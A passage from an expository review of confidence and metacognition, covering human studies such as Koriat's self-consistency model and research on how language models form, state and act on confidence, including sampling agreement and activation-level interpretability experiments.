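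The estimates were still fairly accurate overall, because 89% of the letters students reported were right. The total number of letters they reported was therefore a good guide to how well they remembered a string, even if they could not tell the right letters from the wrong ones.

Koriat measured how many letters came to mind but did not control that number. Students earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on a trial if any letter was wrong, so they also had a reason to leave out letters they doubted. Their confidence may therefore have affected how many letters they reported, as well as being affected by it.

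The account explains why people are confidently wrong on some questions. Suppose a student is asked 100 questions and expects to know the answer whenever one comes to mind, which happens for 60 of them. With ordinary questions, 54 of those 60 answers might be right, so the expectation is correct 90% of the time. Now suppose the questions are like "What is the capital of Australia?", which makes many people think of Sydney. An answer again comes to mind for 60 questions, but 12 of the answers are right. The student feels just as sure but is correct only 20% of the time. If nothing had come to mind, the student would at least have known to look up the answer.

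In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) sorted general knowledge questions by how often they brought any answer to mind and how many of those answers were right. People had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions that brought an answer to mind more often. According to Benjamin and colleagues' summary, people often greatly overestimated their chance of recognizing the right answer when a question readily brought wrong ones to mind. In an earlier study, Koriat had people match English antonyms with antonyms in unrelated languages. Higher ratings went with greater accuracy on items that most people got right, but with more errors on items that most people got wrong.

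Accessibility probably doesn't fully explain the feeling of knowing, because people can have that feeling before they have had time to search. In work described by the National Research Council, Lynne Reder found that people could judge whether they knew an answer faster than they could give it. Reder and Frank Ritter then had people practice parts of arithmetic problems. Seeing the parts more often raised their feeling of knowing, but exposure to the answers did not. Koriat accepts that the familiarity of a question may sometimes matter more at first than whether people can recall its answer. The findings would fit together if people start from how familiar the question is and adjust as fragments come to mind.

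Familiarity with a whole subject may also affect confidence. Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein asked physics and music students to read texts from both fields and predict whether they could judge inferences drawn from them. The students correctly expected to do better in their own field. But within a field, greater expertise went with worse calibration, and the experts were too confident. They seem to have based their predictions on their general knowledge of the subject instead of how well they had understood the text.

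### When people discount ease or reverse its meaning

People can disregard how easily an answer comes to mind if they know the ease comes from something irrelevant, but they need to notice this at the right moment. Jacoby and Kelley had people solve anagrams such as "fscar" and rate how hard each would be for others. Some participants had first read the solutions to half of the anagrams. They solved those anagrams faster and rated them as easier for other people, even though those people would not have seen the solutions.

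This effect disappeared only when the experimenters both warned people about it and had them check, for each anagram, whether its solution had been on the list. Bernstein (2005) describes a similar finding about familiarity, in which people attributed a word's familiarity either to a word shown just before it or to earlier training, depending on whether they had noticed the preceding word. These findings also fit the slow-mouse experiments, in which the students knew about the delay and it did not lower their confidence.

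Discounting ease can make judgments less accurate, even when ease is a biased cue. People who set it aside in the anagram task had to rely on rules, such as that uncommon words are harder to unscramble. To test such rules, Jacoby and Kelley showed another group each solution immediately before its anagram, so that they never experienced the difficulty themselves. This group's ratings predicted actual solving times poorly, and less well than the ratings of people whose experience the earlier list had distorted.

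Ease can also lead people to opposite conclusions, depending on the question. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille and colleagues report that repeated statements seemed less false when people were given no context for the judgment. But when people were asked whether a statement was in use as fake news on social media, they were more inclined to say yes if it had been repeated. This second result is evidence against the idea that ease simply feels good or always makes a statement seem truer, since either should have made people less inclined to say yes. Corneille and colleagues favor an ecological account, in which people interpret repetition by what it usually accompanies in a given setting.

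Jérémy Béna, first author of a later paper, discovered programming errors that could have produced these results. Béna and colleagues corrected the errors and ran two preregistered replications with 540 participants in total, and the main findings held. The change of meaning is therefore fairly well established for judgments about statements. It is less clear how readily people can learn to treat the ease of their own answers as a warning sign, although participants who remembered better in Benjamin and colleagues' third task had at least learned not to be reassured by it.

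### How children come to use the cue

Young children's fluency predicts their accuracy before they clearly use it to judge their own confidence. By the age of five, English-speaking children produce hesitations in speech, such as fillers and hedges. *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue to Their Own Confidence?* reports that these hesitations predicted both whether an answer was right and how confident the child was.

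The cases in which confidence and accuracy did not match are more revealing. In those cases, fillers and hedges did not predict confidence, and children who started speaking sooner were less confident. Fluency seems to have followed accuracy more closely than confidence. But this does not prove that the children ignored fluency, because if it were linked equally strongly to accuracy and confidence, the two links would cancel out in these cases.

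Evidence that children use retrieval speed is clearer at school age. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) describes a study that tested the same 8- and 10-year-olds three times over two school years. Both groups were less confident in slower answers. Over a year, this link strengthened among the 8-year-olds until it was similar to that of the 10-year-olds, for whom it did not strengthen further. This evidence is correlational, so the younger children may have become better at noticing difficulty in general rather than speed in particular.

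Kolloff and colleagues think that children learn to use such cues through experience with learning tasks and with forgetting. Feedback may help, but not quickly. In an earlier experiment with 6-year-olds, Mariëtte van Loon and Claudia Roebers gave some children feedback on whether their confidence had matched their performance. These children recognized more of their mistakes than children who were told only whether their answers were right, but still missed around 70% of them.

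## Consistency: agreement among one's own thoughts or repeated answers

An answer can come to mind easily even when a person's other thoughts count against it. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney at once, then remember hearing that parliament sits in a smaller city, and become unsure. Self-consistency is the agreement among such thoughts, or among the answers that the same person or model gives to a question on different occasions. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat argues that people base their confidence mainly on self-consistency when they choose between two answers.

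### How agreement could produce confidence

Koriat's theory has four steps:

1. The question brings a few considerations to mind, out of a larger pool that it could have brought up. A consideration may be a fact, a hunch, an image or a loose association, and each favors one of the two answers.
2. The person chooses the answer that most of the considerations favor. Each consideration has one equal vote.
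3. When asked how sure they are, the person does not go through the considerations again. They go by what choosing felt like, such as how much doubt they had and how much time and effort they needed.
4. These feelings roughly reflect how lopsided the vote was, so people are more confident when their considerations agreed.

The paper measures agreement with the index 1 − √(p̂q̂), where p̂ and q̂ are the shares of sampled considerations that favor each of the two answers. The square root is the standard deviation of the votes. The index is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if every consideration favors the same answer.

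Suppose a person samples seven considerations, each with a probability of 0.7 of favoring option A. Koriat chose about seven because people who had to list their reasons gave an average of 3.17 per question, and many of the thoughts that influence a choice are hard to put into words. The table shows every possible split of the seven considerations.

| Vote for the winning option | Index | Chance that A wins this way | Chance that B wins this way |
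|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 1.00 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| 6–1 | 0.65 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 5–2 | 0.55 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
| 4–3 | 0.51 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| Total | | 87.4% | 12.6% |

Option A wins about 87% of the time, supported by 74% of the considerations on average. Option B wins only when the sample is unrepresentative, usually by a single consideration, with average support of 61%. People who choose B should therefore be less confident than people who choose A. Similarly, a person who usually chooses A should be less confident on the few occasions when they choose B.

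Koriat also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. If so, about 87% of people would choose A, whether or not it is correct. A researcher could then predict how confident someone is in an answer from how many others give it, even though that person doesn't know what the others said.

### More confident in the popular answer, right or wrong

Ordinary questions cannot test this prediction, because the popular answer is usually the right one. Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), therefore included many questions that mislead people. Forty-one students answered 105 two-option general knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. A clear majority (at least 28 students) chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13. The other 57 had no clear majority.

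In Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), students made similar choices about things they could see, judging which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. The table gives the average rank correlation between confidence and accuracy in all three tasks. Some correlations are based on slightly fewer students, because a correlation can't be computed for a student who was always right or always wrong on a group of items.

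| Task | Students | Items most got right | Correlation on these | Items most got wrong | Correlation on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 41 | 35 | 0.47 | 13 | −0.24 |
| Longer line | 39 | 32 | 0.32 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Larger shape | 41 | 21 | 0.30 | 15 | −0.34 |

When most people got an item wrong, they tended to be surer than the minority who got it right. On the 13 misleading knowledge questions, average confidence was 69%, although only 23% of the answers were right. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle, meaning that confidence rises with how many people would give an answer, not with whether it is correct. In the 2012 paper, Koriat adds that people who are wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia become sure by the same process as people who are sure that Paris is the capital of France.

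There were few misleading items, especially for the lines, but the pattern also appeared when people bet money. Koriat had 26 other students bet up to ten shekels on each of their judgments about 32 pairs of shapes. On the pairs that mislead most people, the students bet more on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

However, confidence also depended on whether the majority was right. Koriat matched the 13 misleading knowledge questions with 13 others that had majorities of about the same size. Students were 15.8 percentage points more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer when the majority was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. If confidence depended on popularity alone, the two gaps should have been about equal. Perhaps some students in the minority on the misleading questions remembered the right answer. Koriat acknowledged in 2012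 that people may base some answers on a single very strong consideration, which a theory that gives every consideration equal weight leaves out.

Popular answers might also have higher average confidence because confident people tend to give them. To check this, Koriat compared each person's confidence when they gave their usual answer with their confidence when they gave a different one. In an unpublished study from 1981, three students guessed the meanings of the same 84 pairs of foreign words 20 times, usually once a day. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer, by about 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. With the shapes, which 41 students judged five times each, average confidence was 74% in usual answers and 67% in unusual ones, excluding pairs for which a student always gave the same answer.

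The students' first confidence ratings, made before they had repeated any answers, averaged 75% for shape judgments that they would repeat at least twice in the next four rounds and 68% for the others. So although repeating an answer can raise confidence, this does not explain the result.

### Why consistency makes people overconfident

A person can give the same wrong answer every time, so if people base their confidence on how consistently their thoughts favor an answer, they will tend to be overconfident even without wishful thinking. Koriat tested this by comparing confidence with both how often people repeated an answer and how often they were right, using 36 knowledge questions and 36 pairs of shapes with similar levels of agreement among students.

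| | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Answers repeated the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 74% | 62% | 87% |
| Shapes | 73% | 57% | 80% |

The students' confidence ratings were 12 and 16 points higher than their accuracy, but lower than the rate at which they repeated their answers. The gap between confidence and accuracy is partly due to Koriat's inclusion of many items chosen to mislead. The ratings matched neither quantity well, so the comparison does not show that students were estimating how likely they were to repeat an answer. It does show how someone could judge fairly well how settled their opinion is and still be overconfident about the facts.

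### Do people really use agreement as a cue?

None of these experiments changed how well people's considerations agreed while keeping everything else the same. Koriat inferred agreement from how many people gave an answer and how often one person repeated it. By the standards set out earlier, this is correlational evidence about cue use. A single strong association between Australia and Sydney could also make "Sydney" a popular, stable and confident answer, without people weighing several considerations.

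In the 2008 data, when people who chose the majority answer to a question were more confident, people who chose the minority answer also tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.69 across 104 questions. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that a more one-sided pool of considerations should make people who choose the majority answer more confident and people who choose the minority answer slightly less confident.

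Koriat attributes this to accessibility, or how much a question brings to mind in total, which the previous section described as a basis for the feeling of knowing. Someone who has heard a lot about a subject may feel surer of any answer about it. In statistical terms, agreement would correspond to a sample's variance and accessibility to its size, which both affect how much a statistician trusts a result. The theory fits the data much better with accessibility included, but Koriat added it after seeing the correlation.

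However, Koriat cites an experiment in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who had to list one. All four reasons supported the answer, so counting them as votes would not predict a drop. According to Koriat, people found it hard to come up with four reasons, and this feeling of difficulty affected their confidence more than the content of the reasons did. This fits the third step of the theory, in which people judge by how choosing felt, but it also makes the theory harder to distinguish from one in which people use only fluency.

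### Speed as a cheap stand-in for consistency

Response time could give people a rough idea of how well their considerations agreed without them keeping count. To show how, Koriat added a stopping rule to the theory. Under this rule, people stop as soon as three considerations in a row favor the same answer. If they reach a maximum number of considerations first, they go with the majority.

With a maximum of seven considerations and the same probability of 0.7, the first three all favor A 34% of the time and all favor B only 3% of the time. Across all possible sequences, people who choose A need an average of 4.7 considerations, compared with 5.5 for people who choose B. If each consideration takes time, the popular answer is also the faster one. Koriat found the same result in simulations with a range of probabilities and calls speed a "frugal cue" for self-consistency.

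Real response times mostly followed this pattern. Students took 4.1 seconds on average to choose the majority answer about two shapes and 5.4 seconds to choose the minority answer. Slower answers were less likely to be right on knowledge questions that most people got right (a correlation of −0.26), but more likely to be right on the misleading questions (0.20). Students were still less confident in their slower answers to both kinds of question.

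The link between speed and repetition was weaker than the theory suggests. Koriat found that students took 4.27 seconds to give answers they later repeated and 4.53 seconds to give answers they later changed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second round the difference was clear (2.23 seconds against 3.03), but by then students could have remembered their earlier answers.

Koriat cautions that speed may be a useful sign of consistency for researchers even if people don't base their confidence on it. The experiment with reversed dots does not settle whether they do, because the reversal also gave observers conflicting evidence.

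### Confidence in a distorted perception

Researchers can control what people see more easily than which considerations come to mind. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (Caziot and Mamassian, 2021), 16 observers, including one of the two authors, judged whether a striped pattern was tilted left or right of vertical. Just before it, they saw another pattern for half a second. If that pattern was tilted strongly to the left, a vertical one shown afterwards looked tilted to the right. They also judged whether a patch was red or green, after seeing a colored patch that shifted their perception in a similar way. After each pair of judgments, they chose the one they were more confident in. Because one judgment was about tilt and the other about color, they could not simply pick the stronger stimulus.

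When people judge which way a pattern tilts, they should be least confident when it looks vertical. If they could sense that an earlier pattern had biased their perception, they would instead be least confident when the pattern really was vertical. Caziot and Mamassian measured how far the earlier pattern shifted perception, response time and confidence, in units of each observer's sensory noise. The shifts were 0.80, 0.95 and 0.89 for tilt, and 2.14, 2.00 and 1.78 for color. Confidence shifted about as far as perception did, so the observers gave no sign of knowing that they were biased.

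A second experiment biased perception more slowly, by showing mostly left-tilted patterns in some blocks and mostly right-tilted ones in others. The three shifts were again similar (0.62, 0.66 and 0.57). The same method did not bias color judgments, so it provides no test for color.

Caziot and Mamassian conclude that confidence is an estimate of whether one would make the same judgment again, not of whether the judgment is correct. Their experiments are stronger evidence than Koriat's that confidence can diverge from accuracy, because they changed people's perception while the pattern stayed the same. They are weaker evidence that people estimate repeatability, because an observer who was trying to estimate the probability of being right, but didn't know about the bias, would give the same ratings. The results also fit a first-order account, in which a single distorted signal produces both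 the answer and the confidence, without the person sampling several considerations.

### Repeated answers from a language model

With language models, researchers can measure consistency directly, usually as the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Another score is semantic entropy, for which a program first groups answers that mean the same, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, then

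semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings spread out. Suppose six of ten runs give "Canberra". Agreement on the most common answer is 0.6 whatever the other four runs give, while semantic entropy is 0.67 if all four give "Sydney" and 1.23 if each gives a different city.

This resembles Koriat's theory, but the resemblance is only partial.

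| | A person, in Koriat's theory | A language model, with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What agrees or disagrees | Considerations behind one answer | Complete answers from separate runs |
| Where the samples come from | A pool of thoughts largely shared with other people | The model's probabilities for one prompt |
| Whether samples affect each other | Probably, since one thought leads to another | No, if each run starts afresh |
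| How the final choice is made | By a rough majority of considerations | By a program that counts the answers |
| Who can notice the agreement | The person, through doubt, effort and time | Only the program |

The last difference matters most for whether consistency can serve as a cue. A person who hesitates between Sydney and Canberra experiences the conflict while answering, so it can affect their confidence. Disagreement between a language model's runs cannot affect its confidence if it answers only once, although it may consider some of the alternatives in its reasoning trace.

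If a model answers immediately with one token, sampled from its unaltered probabilities, a single run contains the same information as repeated sampling, because the probability of "A" is also the expected share of runs that answer "A". This stops being true when the model first writes a reasoning trace, because the probability of the final answer then depends on that trace. Another run might reach a different answer and give it a probability just as high. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a finding by Utkarsh Bahuguna that commitment to the final answer was just as strong in runs that disagreed with the majority as in runs that agreed with it.

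The consensuality principle also means something different when a program scores each answer by the share of runs that gave it, because it then follows from how the score is calculated. Whenever a wrong answer is the most common, it must score higher than the right one. In people, the principle was an empirical finding, and the confidence gap was smaller when the majority was wrong.

### When a model keeps making the same mistake

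Agreement is a useful confidence score only if a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model is right on three of eight runs. If its five wrong answers are all different, the right answer still wins the vote. If all five are the same, that wrong answer wins with an agreement of 0.625.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes such repetition more likely. The main comparison used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without writing a reasoning trace. Each size has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Althoubi counted each size in each mode as a separate model and added four others, making eight. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and science problems and other exam questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

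To measure repetition, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. With n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six are different, C is zero.

Repetition was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems), by a median of 0.13. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Repetition also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems when Althoubi included only those on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. This check was needed because reasoning reduced the number of errors, and the problems that remained might have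 been ones that invite a particular mistake. The main weakness is that both models come from one family. Many of the individual differences were also too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

Agreement remained a good confidence score all the same. The table gives its AUROC, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier.

| Model | Problems | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
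| Qwen3-8B | 500 mathematics problems | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 mathematics problems | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-8B | The other four sets | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | The other four sets | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Reasoning made agreement slightly less informative but far from useless, so the paper's title overstates the problem. Reasoning also did not make voting less effective overall. Models repeated their errors more with reasoning, but this could change the outcome on far fewer problems. They were right on fewer than half of their runs for 14% of problems, compared with 37% without reasoning. On the mathematics set, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

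Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit how well any confidence signal can separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Gemma-3-12B got 39% of a set of four-option science questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. Althoubi calculated that if the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, about half of its right answers were lucky. No signal from the model could distinguish those from wrong guesses, so the best possible AUROC would be 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which looks better compared with that limit than with a perfect score of 1.

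Errors that a model repeats are much harder to catch. Hexiang Tan and colleagues, whose work Althoubi describes, took 15 answers per question and separated out the errors that a model made every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these, compared with 0.88 for other errors. The low figure follows almost directly from how they chose the errors, because semantic entropy is zero when all 15 answers mean the same thing, and no right answer can score lower. The more informative finding is that such errors did not become rarer in larger models, and sometimes became more common.

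Answers can also agree for reasons irrelevant to the question. Althoubi cites a study by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had apparently come from models favoring options in certain positions.

Althoubi tried weighting votes by token probability and other confidence measures, in 280 combinations of method, model and problem set. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer, or did equally well, 98.5% of the time, and when they differed the weighted vote was right in only 56% of cases. In a formula combining six signals, a more probable final answer counted in favor of being right for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, but against it with reasoning. Whether one signal counts for or against an answer in such a formula depends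 on the other five, so this does not show that high token probability on its own would be a sign of a wrong answer.

### Teaching a model to state its own agreement

A developer can try to train a model to state a confidence that reflects how often it gives the same answer across repeated samples. The developer asks the model each training question many times, calculates the share of runs that gave each answer, and trains the model to state that share along with the answer. If eight of ten runs gave "Canberra", the model learns to write "Canberra" followed by 0.8. After training, it can state a confidence in a single run, which takes much less computation than sampling ten answers every time.

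The trained model still does not observe its other possible answers, so it has to use the question and its own processing to predict how much they would agree. This is closer to Koriat's account, in which people go by signs of how well their considerations agreed rather than counting them. The prediction can work on new questions only if the model has such signs and they indicate the same level of agreement as they did in training.

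This kind of training doesn't require the developer to know the right answers, but it can teach a model to be confident in wrong answers it gives consistently. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" on nine of ten runs would learn to state a confidence of 0.9 in that answer. Training it on whether its answers were right could lower that number, but only for questions similar to ones the developer already has answers to.

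## What a language model's stated confidence is based on

A model can also state a confidence without any such training. When it writes "0.95" after "Canberra", the number might reflect the token probability of "Canberra", the model's rough counterpart to fluency. Or the model might process the question and the finished answer together and base the number on how well they fit.

These are the first-order and second-order accounts, which Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed for human confidence in 2017. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate signal that usually agrees with the one behind the answer but can contradict it.

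The accounts predict different things about whether people can notice their own errors. Suppose someone gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right. On a second look, 18 of the 30 wrong answers seem wrong to them, and so do 7 of the 70 right ones. Of the 25 answers that seem wrong, 18 are (72%), so this person can correctly conclude that an answer they just gave is probably a mistake. A purely first-order judge could not do this, because they would have chosen the other option if the evidence had favored it.

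The contrast is weaker when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "Sydney" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25, and writes the most probable one. It could use the same three numbers to report that "Canberra" is more likely to be wrong than right, but not to conclude that "Sydney" is a better answer. So a model that only doubts its answer is weaker evidence for a second-order account than one that replaces it with a better one.

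### Where the confidence forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for the source of its stated confidence. The model first gave short answers to trivia questions, without reasoning. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model got 77% of the answers right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

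A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, 62 in this case. In every layer, each token has an activation, a list of 5,376 numbers that the layer updates. Part of each update comes from attention, by which a token's position takes in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. Three positions matter here:

- the colon before the answer, where the model chose the answer's first token
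- the line break just after the answer
- the final colon of the prompt, where the model writes its confidence.

The activation at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that activation already contains the model's confidence, the model must have computed it before the request. The researchers tested this by altering activations in several ways.

They first tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to an activation. They took 25 correct answers with very high stated confidence and 25 correct answers with very low stated confidence, then subtracted the low group's average activation from the high group's to get the pattern. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but mainly in layers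 30 to 35. It had no effect at the colon before the answer or at the token just after the line break.

The researchers next used patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single position in a single layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

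The swap experiment replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question, while leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. Activations from low-confidence answers lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and activations from high-confidence answers raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect.

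Finally, they blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When it could not attend to the line break, about 21% changed. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20% changed, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

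These experiments are good evidence that the model forms much of its confidence before anyone asks for a rating. However, the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which might itself have led it to evaluate that answer. The line break is also only one of several routes by which information about confidence reaches the rating. In the longer prompt with ten levels, preventing all later positions from reading the line break changed 20% of the ratings, compared with 50% when they were prevented from reading the answer's last token.

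Kumaran and colleagues got similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B and with mathematics and exam questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break also worked. But replacing the activation there with an average made no difference, probably because the reasoning trace held the same information, especially at its end.

### Is it an evaluation of the answer?

Kumaran and colleagues tested how well token probabilities could predict a model's stated confidence. For each answer, they measured the average, lowest, highest and variance of the tokens' log probabilities, as well as the log probabilities of the first and last tokens. These six measures together explained about 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the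 answer fits the question than token probabilities provide, as a second-order account holds.

The 38% alone does not establish this. An activation of 5,376 numbers can contain almost anything the model has processed so far, so it should predict the rating whatever the rating depends on. The model might, for example, be more confident about geography than about sport, or about famous people than obscure ones. These habits involve no evaluation of the answer, yet token probabilities could miss them. The six measures also describe only the tokens the model wrote, not how probable the alternatives were. A first-order account could include those probabilities, because they are part of the signal that produced the answer.

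The swap experiment rules out length as an explanation, because the researchers matched the swapped questions and answers for length. It also shows that the line break holds more than the details of a particular answer, since the ratings moved toward the confidence of the answer that the activation came from. But the researchers did not match the topics or how well known the subjects were, so the swap may have transferred a signal that the subject is famous rather than a signal that the answer fits. Either would raise confidence. The steering experiment has the same limitation.

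The null results at the colon before the answer are evidence against a simple first-order account, in which the model copies its confidence from the state that chose the answer's first token. They don't rule out a less direct version, in which the model recomputes at later positions how strongly the question suggests the answer. The model could do this because the answer was already in the prompt and those positions could still attend to the question. Such a judgment would be close to judging by fluency.

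The null results may also depend on the type of question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and examined the activation at the same position, just before the answer. It explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, including 27 percentage points that token probability could not explain. This experiment did not test whether changing the activation would change the rating. Still, a model given all the options could compare them before it chooses, so the evaluation need not come after the answer.

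Keeping the question and changing the answer is a better way to separate the answer from its topic. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues did this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), using Gemma 3 27B and 1,929 trivia questions. They paired each question with the model's own answer and with three wrong answers from another model. The prompt presented the wrong answers as coming from a candidate.

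| Wrong answer shown | Average stated confidence | Share the model accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.31 | 31% |
| On the topic but clearly wrong | 0.12 | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question | 0.06 | 2% |

The questions were the same in all three rows, so neither their topic nor their difficulty can explain the differences. The model's confidence must depend partly on how the answer relates to the question. This is consistent with both accounts, because an unrelated answer would also have a low token probability. A more direct test would compare the model's confidence with the token probabilities of these supplied answers.

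A model's judgment of how well an answer fits is also different from whether the answer is true. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, replaced two small models' wrong answers with the right ones and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The models' preference for high confidence numbers rose in some cases, barely changed in others and fell sharply in others. A model that mistakenly associates Australia's capital with Sydney may rate "Canberra" as a worse answer than "Sydney", however carefully it compares the two.

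### Noticing and correcting errors

In the main part of their study of errors, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 7,227 trivia questions and had it rate its confidence. They then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Token probability predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among the wrong answers, token probability could not predict which ones the model would reject (0.481), but stated confidence could (0.737). If the verdicts and the stated confidence both came from token probability, token probability should have predicted the verdicts on the wrong answers too. This is stronger evidence against the simple first-order account than the unexplained variance is. It is less clear that the model evaluates its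 answers soundly, because "How likely is this to be right?" and "Is this correct?" are nearly the same question. A habit such as doubting answers about obscure subjects would probably affect the model's responses to both.

The researchers checked two such explanations. The words and lengths of the questions and answers barely predicted the verdicts (0.564), whereas the activation at the line break predicted them almost perfectly (0.986). They also estimated how well the model knew each answer by sampling 20 responses and counting how many were right. After they controlled for this, the activation still helped to predict whether the model would change its answer. Question difficulty therefore does not seem to fully explain the model's doubts, though the researchers did not try to predict stated confidence in either check.

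Letting the model then give a second answer raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Its first answer was already the one it treated as most probable, so the researchers take the improvement as a sign that a separate evaluation had changed which answer it ranked highest. A simpler possibility is that reasoning may have improved the second answers without any earlier evaluation. The prompt had forbidden reasoning in the first answers, but the second ones often contained some.

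Among wrong answers that the model changed, the activation at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than chance. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B was similar (0.679 for the activation against 0.575 for the combination). The extra reasoning cannot explain this because the activation came from before the second answer, but the effect is small.

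Asking a model to check its answer does not always give a better confidence score than token probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two in five small models. The self-check score was the probability of "true" in response to a true-or-false query, and the baseline was the average token probability of the chosen option.

| Model | Science questions: token probability | Science questions: self-check | Common misconceptions: token probability | Common misconceptions: self-check |
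|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Not listed here | Slightly better | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Not listed here | Worse | 0.614 | 0.494 |

The figures are AUROCs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check clearly captured information that the baseline did not, but it helped much less on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. This would be expected if the check relies on the same mistaken beliefs as the answer, much as people in Koriat's studies were confident in popular errors. However, a stronger baseline was available, because adding up the log probabilities of an option's tokens often gave a better score than averaging them, as the baseline did.

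### Acting on confidence

If a model's confidence is more than a number it writes on request, it should affect what the model does. In the multiple-choice experiments above, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in four models, then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its earlier token probabilities were a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty was.

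The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. It declined to answer 28% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. This shows that the pattern they added affects whether the model answers. The result is weaker evidence that the pattern represents confidence, because they derived the pattern by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to the fifth option, declining, with cases in which it did not. The pattern may therefore partly represent a preference for declining.

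Stated confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers say this fits a second-order account but does not by itself establish one.

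Stated confidence still seems to share some of its basis with token probability, even if it also depends on other things. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identified patterns in that model's activations that tracked how uncertain its answer probabilities were on multiple-choice questions. The same patterns carried over to other sets of questions, to the model's stated confidence and to its decisions about whether to delegate a question. Steering the model with these patterns changed how often it delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model probably has other ways to reach these decisions.

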